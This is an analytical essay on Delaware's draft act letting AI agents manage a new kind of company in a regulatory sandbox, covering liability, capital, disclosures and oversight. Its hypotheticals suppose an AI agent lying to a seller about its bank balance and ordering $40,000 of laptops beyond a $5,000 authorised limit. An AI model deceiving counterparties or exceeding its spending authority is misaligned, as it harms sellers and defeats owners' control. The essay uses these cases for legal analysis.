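More than two million companies have their legal home in Delaware. They pay over $2 billion a year in taxes and fees, about a third of the state's revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware. The state legislature set up an AI Commission in 2024 (Delaware Public Media, 2026), and House Joint Resolution 7 of 2025 directed the commission to work on a sandbox for AI agents. Early in that work, Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission that officials had "way more questions than any kind of answer", Government Technology reported.

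A committee of the commission spent about a year on the subject. The result is the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a 36-page draft dated 2 June. The principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, is a corporate lawyer in Wilmington. Norm Ai, which sells AI compliance software, leads the public-private partnership that is working out how industry will take part. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced the draft. Spotlight Delaware expects a bill in 2027. It would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it creates a tax.

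The timetable is tight. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027 and the state took the full six months allowed for opening the programme, the sandbox would run for 30 months, from 1 January 2028 to 1 July 2030. A test may last up to 24 months (section 8007), so only companies registered in the first half of 2028 would get the full time. The whole Act would also expire on 1 July 2030. The draft has no rule on what would then happen to a seller's unpaid claim, although its procedure for claims against a dissolved company can take three years (section 81-604).

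| Design choice | Rule in the draft | Sections | Closest older rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the status | The company, with the AI agent as its manager | 81-102, 81-301 | A young shop assistant binds the shop without owing the price |
| Whose mind counts | The company knows what the AI agent knows | 81-103 | Imputed knowledge in agency law |
| Ability | A committee approves the applicant's plan | 8006 | A German court approves a minor's business |
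| Scope | A filed purpose, which outsiders are deemed to know | 81-103, 81-204 | *Ultra vires* |
| Money | Capital that the owner must keep up | 81-102, 81-402, 81-403 | The peculium, with a duty to refill it |
| Supervision | One owner, signed records and a state administrator | 81-301, 81-401, 8009 | A guardian who reports to a court |

### A person in one role

The company is the legal person, so it can own property, owe money, sue and be sued. The AI agent counts as a "person" only where the draft refers to the manager (section 81-102). Section 81-301 makes the manager "an agent of the AIC", so the software would be a legal agent by statute, even though the Restatement's definition does not allow this.

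The AI agent would have duties but hardly any rights. The company's operating agreement, its internal rulebook, binds the AI agent, but only the company and its owner may enforce it (section 81-206). Only the owner, whom the draft calls the member, may start a lawsuit in the company's name (section 81-702), although Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file lawsuits as well as defend them.

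This is close to Schirmer's "sophisticated servant", who has only the legal capacity the job requires. The weak point is enforcement, because the AI agent must record every action but the draft does not name anyone responsible for a missing record. One more sentence in the bill could make the owner responsible.

The drafters could also stop calling the AI agent a person. They need the word only so that rules about "persons" cover the manager, and they could write "a person or the manager" in those rules instead. That would give a judge in Utah, where the law bars government bodies from recognising AI personhood, less reason to hesitate over a Delaware company.

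### What the company knows and intends

Section 81-103 presumes that the AI agent and the company know any fact that the AI agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the AI agent intended its acts and any results that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen.

These presumptions would help the seller whose buyer's AI agent lied about its bank balance. The law would presume that the company knew the true figure and intended the seller to rely on the false one, even though no human saw the message. Under the Singapore judges' approach in the Quoine case, the seller would have to look for a programmer who knew.

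But the presumptions apply only to the AI agent and the company. The owner loses its protection if it "used the AIC to engage in fraud" (section 81-303), and an owner who never saw the message did not do that, so it would stay protected. The seller would win its fraud claim, but only against a company with $10,000. The draft also does not make clear whether the presumptions apply to an ordinary fraud claim or only to the chapter's own rules.

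The words "can derive" are too broad, because a language model trained on a large part of the internet can derive an enormous number of facts. If the supply company resold a used printer that its maker had recalled for catching fire, the company might be presumed to know about the recall because the notice was somewhere in the training data. A human buyer would be treated as knowing only what she had learned or had reason to know. A better rule would cover whatever the AI agent read or wrote while doing the job, which the logs can show. A legislator could apply that rule to every business that uses an AI agent. Under the bill as drafted, a firm that runs the same software without forming an AIC would escape the presumption.

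### Admission without a test

Before the committee admits a firm, it must decide whether the firm understands its innovation and has a sufficient plan to test, monitor, assess and end it while protecting counterparties (section 8006). Nobody has to test the AI agent before then. The Bavarian court that refused to let a minor run a solar installation examined the child's own knowledge of tax and bookkeeping. Delaware's committee would examine the firm instead of the agent, much as if the court had examined the child's father.

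The schedule leaves little time for testing. The Secretary of State's office has ten business days to review an application and consult other agencies, and the committee must normally decide within 30 days of the filing. But the committee may attach conditions to an approval, so without any change to the draft it could require 3,000 faultless simulated orders before an AI agent may spend up to $5,000 at a time.

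The committee may also exempt an applicant from state rules, though an agency can veto exemptions from the rules it administers. Banking is the only business the draft forbids outright. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could run even a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz said "fair enough", then added that he did not believe a company would do that.

The AI agent can change a great deal after it is admitted. The operating agreement must summarise its structure, abilities and training, but the owner may alter all three without amending the agreement as long as the summary stays correct (section 81-205). A summary such as "a large language model that can browse websites and make payments" would stay correct through several generations of models. The bill doesn't require a new approval after an update. It also doesn't address copies, so a firm admitted with one buying agent could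 later run a hundred. The administrator could make a rule requiring notice of updates and copies.

### Whom the company may deal with

Section 8007 allows tests only "with a counterparty". Section 8001 defines a counterparty as an entity and excludes individuals from the definition of "entity". Together, these sections appear to stop an AIC from dealing with consumers at all. A laptop seller that is a company could sell to the supply company, but a sole proprietor could not. On a literal reading, an AIC could not hire a shop assistant, which the AI agent at Andon Market in San Francisco does.

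The drafters may not have meant this. Elsewhere they keep consumer protection law in force and tell counterparties where to take consumer complaints, which would be odd if no counterparty could be a consumer. Limiting the first tests to businesses would be sensible, because a business can check a register and price the risk. But a bill should state that limit explicitly and specify whether a sale to an individual binds anybody.

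Section 8008 lists what the company must disclose before it interacts with a counterparty. The list includes:

- the owner's name, contact details and registration number;
- the existence of the liability shield;
- the temporary nature of the test and its expected end date;
- the fact that the state does not endorse it;
- where to complain;
- the rule that the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, will hear any dispute.

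These disclosures would keep the AI agent from passing for a human shopper. But they omit the two facts the laptop seller most needs, which are how much the agent may spend and how much money the company has.

### The purpose clause returns

Every AIC must file a "reasonably detailed" statement of purpose, and it has the power to do what is necessary or convenient within that purpose (section 81-204). The bill treats everyone except the owner as knowing what the filing contains (section 81-103). Similarly, English courts once treated a fuel merchant as knowing that his customer was registered to make gowns.

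Suppose the firm's supply company, with its $10,000, is an AIC whose filed purpose is "buying office supplies, up to $5,000 an order". The AI agent orders the $40,000 of laptops from a seller that never looked at the filing. The seller cannot claim it reasonably believed the AI agent had authority, because the law treats it as having read the limit. A judge might even hold the order void because the company lacked the power to make it, since the draft has no counterpart to section 3.04 of the Model Business Corporation Act, which keeps such contracts valid. The seller takes the laptops back and loses $6,000.

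The result changes if the cap appears only in the operating agreement. Outsiders are deemed to know that agreement only if someone gave them a copy, and if the agreement and the filing conflict, the filing prevails for outsiders who reasonably relied on it (section 81-207). A seller that relied on the filing's phrase "buying office supplies" would then have a good claim to the price, if laptops count as office supplies.

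A seller's software could check the filing before each sale, but the filing is prose with no separate field for a spending limit. The owner can also amend it at any time, and the change takes effect on filing, so a seller that checks at 9 a.m. is deemed to know about an amendment filed at 10. The bill should make the spending limit machine-readable, add it to the required disclosures and let a seller rely for a day or so on the version it checked.

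The owner also faces consequences if the company goes outside its purpose. A creditor can ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve the company (section 81-601), and the owner is liable if it "caused or allowed" business that it knew or should have known was outside the purpose (section 81-303). If the logs recorded three oversized orders the week before the laptops, the firm would have trouble arguing that it could not have known. The section does not specify what the owner owes, or to whom, but the $6,000 would be the natural measure.

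### Does the owner have a shield?

An AIC must be "adequately capitalized". Its assets must exceed its debts plus a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash. It must also be able to stay in business and pay its debts when they fall due, and have enough capital for what it does (section 81-102). The draft leaves the minimum to the Secretary of State and gives no figure, so legislators would be voting without knowing how much an AIC must hold.

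Section 81-303 makes the company's debts "solely" its own. The owner is not liable for them, "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise", merely for being the owner. But section 81-402 requires the owner to add capital whenever the company needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and section 81-403 lets a creditor enforce this duty on the company's behalf.

These sections conflict when the company makes an expensive mistake. Suppose the minimum is $5,000, the supply company has its $10,000, the laptop order binds it, and a thief has diverted the laptops. The company owes $40,000. To be adequately capitalised, it needs assets of more than $45,000, so the owner must add just over $35,000. The seller can sue to make the owner add the money, and the company then pays the whole price, so on this reading the shield hardly protects the owner.

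The owner would reply that this is liability "by way of contribution", which section 81-303 rules out. The seller would answer that the owner is paying its own debt to the company, and that a right given expressly to creditors must have some effect. The seller has the stronger argument, because section 81-303 protects the owner only from liability "solely by reason of" being the owner, and the duty to add capital is in a separate section. But a court could rule either way.

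| How a court reads the draft | Seller's loss if the laptops are recovered | Seller's loss if a thief has them |
|---|---|---|
| The order is outside the filed purpose and binds nobody | $6,000 | $40,000 |
| The order binds the company and the owner adds nothing | $0 | $30,000 |
| The order binds the company and the owner must add capital | $0 | $0, if the owner can pay |

The owner may be unable to pay. Only an entity organised in Delaware can apply to the sandbox (section 8005), so every owner would be a company or something similar, usually with limited liability. The applicant must prove when it applies that it is adequately capitalised, but nothing requires it to remain so.

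Three smaller provisions also affect what sellers receive. The company must reimburse its owner for most liabilities that come with ownership (section 81-704), and the exceptions do not include the duty to add capital. Read literally, this provision would let the owner pay in $35,000 and ask for it back. If the company is wound up, the owner ranks as a creditor for any money it has lent the company (section 81-606), which resembles the Roman master's deduction from the slave's fund. But the company may not pay its owner anything that would leave the company short of capital. This rule is stricter than the Roman one, which required a creditor to prove malice.

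The $1,000 annual tax on each company discourages an owner from splitting one business among many. In the earlier example, splitting saved the owner $475 a year, while the tax on nineteen extra companies would cost $19,000. But the tax would be trivial for a business with much larger risks, and the draft has no rule that adds up liability across companies with the same owner.

### Who watches the AI agent

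Under the draft, the AI agent acts without prior approval and records every action in a signed record for later review. The firm must keep its records for two years after its test ends (section 8010), but some claimants may have three years to sue. No section expressly requires anyone to read the records. The owner owes the company duties of loyalty and care, so an owner that never read them might be in breach, but a seller gets no direct benefit from those duties.

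The administrator, who is the Secretary of State or someone she designates, may suspend a firm at once and order its AIC dissolved if there are reasonable grounds to believe the firm is breaking the law or is about to. The firm can appeal to the committee, but not to a court (section 8009). Suspending a firm before it can appeal is sensible, but barring court review is harder to defend, particularly since the Secretary of State chairs the committee that hears the appeal.

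Creditors too can ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve a company that lacks capital or a working AI agent, much as the Indian worshipper sued on behalf of an idol whose manager had betrayed it. The seller therefore doesn't have to rely on an official who may be too busy, or too supportive of the programme, to intervene.

The draft deals with abandonment better than most proposals. If the AI agent stops working, the owner must run the company itself and appoint a replacement within 30 days. If the owner dissolves or goes bankrupt, the company has no owner and is dissolved too, and the court may appoint a receiver to pay its debts. But the draft does not provide for suspending the AI agent's access to the bank account in the meantime, so the agent could keep buying things until someone noticed.

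### The case for the bill

*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) makes the case for the bill. John Nay, the chief executive of Norm Ai, and his co-author argue that a ban would fail because AI agents already trade and nothing in the law of several states clearly stops one from running a company. They say that giving the software a legal form creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". If the United States gives businesses run by AI agents no accountable way to operate, they expect those businesses to move offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach.

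Patrick Callahan, who chairs the drafting committee, says Morgan Stanley already gives AI agents access to its stock trading platforms. He told a meeting in June that nobody is clearly accountable when such dealings go wrong.

That overstates the gap, since a seller can generally sue the firm whose software placed the order. If the firm is known and solvent, the new company gives the seller a second defendant with less money. The argument is stronger when the owner disappears, since the company's money and registered address would remain.

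The offshore argument is also weaker than it seems. An applicant must disclose its criminal record, open its books to audit and accept the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts, so people who want anonymity will not apply. The applicants will mostly be firms that courts can already reach, and the sandbox would reveal little about those who stay out.

A stronger argument is that legislators know very little about how AI-run companies behave, and that a small programme with an end date is a low-risk way to find out. The programme's value depends on how much of what happens in it becomes public.

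### Too generous, or not generous enough

Critics disagree about the shield. The Berkeley law professor Andrew Baker called it too generous and insufficiently justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). *Delaware Contemplates an "Artificial Intelligence Company"* (Jenkins, 2026) mentions that the law professor Ann Lipton has questioned whether it would protect owners at all. Jenkins, who writes for corporate lawyers, objects to the aim itself, asking why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

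The text gives some support to both professors. Lipton's doubt is justified if courts enforce the duty to add capital, and Baker's is justified if they do not, because a firm could then run a dangerous business through a company with whatever minimum the Secretary of State had set. Even then, Section 81-302 preserves the owner's liability under other law for its own conduct, so a person injured by a badly chosen AI agent could sue the firm for carelessness in choosing it. The exception for a "willful violation of law" is also wider than it sounds, because the draft defines the phrase to include violations that the person should have known about.

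*Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, by The Innovation Attorney, also questions whether a court outside Delaware would respect the shield when one of its own residents sues. The draft addresses this for contracts, because counterparties who receive the disclosures accept Delaware's courts. But an Ohio pedestrian hit by an AIC's delivery robot has not accepted them, so she could sue in Ohio, where the judge would decide how much weight to give Delaware's law.

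It is therefore hard to see who would apply. A Delaware firm can already put $10,000 into an ordinary limited liability company and let software place its orders. The owner has no statutory duty to top up the company's capital, and no statute presumes that the owner knows everything the software could derive. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive to join would be the liability shield, but an ordinary company offers a better one. The sandbox's advantages are exemptions from state rules and certainty that an AI agent may lawfully be the manager.

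### Insurance, secrecy and the drafters' interests

Owners and creditors may find little insurance. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* describes the AIC, which has no directors or officers, as arguably an entirely new challenge for insurers that cover directors and officers. Buchalter's *Are You Covered for the Risk?* (2026) reports that some of these insurers are developing AI exclusions, the broadest of which would apply to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". A policy with that exclusion would cover almost nothing for a company that does everything through an AI agent.

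Policies of this kind pay for claims about mismanagement, so the laptop seller would not have benefited much anyway. Accident insurance matters more to outsiders. The draft allows an AIC to buy insurance but does not require it. The committee could require accident insurance before admitting any business that can injure people. If an applicant could not find an insurer, that would give the state useful evidence about the risk.

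Applications, incident reports and most other records that reach the state would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law (section 8011). Quinn's article treats this exemption as the big open question about the plan. Firms have trade secrets to protect, and the state may share records with other regulators. But the committee is not required to publish interim results, and its final report is due up to six months after the last test ends, when the Act could already have expired. Legislators deciding whether to make the form permanent would then depend on whatever the committee had chosen to publish earlier. Publishing each complaint and suspension within a month, with trade secrets removed, would add little burden.

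The people who would report on the experiment also have reasons to like it. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the official who would run the programme and the founder of a firm that helped to design it published the case for it together. Patibanda-Sanchez has told the commission that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Norm Ai sells the sort of software that an AIC would need to check its AI agent's authority, though the draft does not require anyone to buy it.

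The attorney general and the chief justice would sit on the committee, but they would be outnumbered. Seven of the ten voting seats belong to the Secretary of State or to people she or the governor appoints, and six votes are enough to admit an applicant. The chief justice's seat is also a problem because the chief justice leads the court that hears appeals from the Court of Chancery. An evaluator from outside the state government, with access to the records and a right to publish, would be a better safeguard.

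Congress may act before Delaware does. On 26 October James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer demanding documents on safety assessments and industry's involvement. According to TechSpot, Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter.

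Quinn notes that several states, including Wyoming, recognise businesses governed by blockchain software, but that Delaware's plan stands out because it names AI agents as managers. Argentina's bill for a "non-human corporation" is the most similar, but it requires a human promoter, whereas the owner in Delaware's sandbox could not be a human being.
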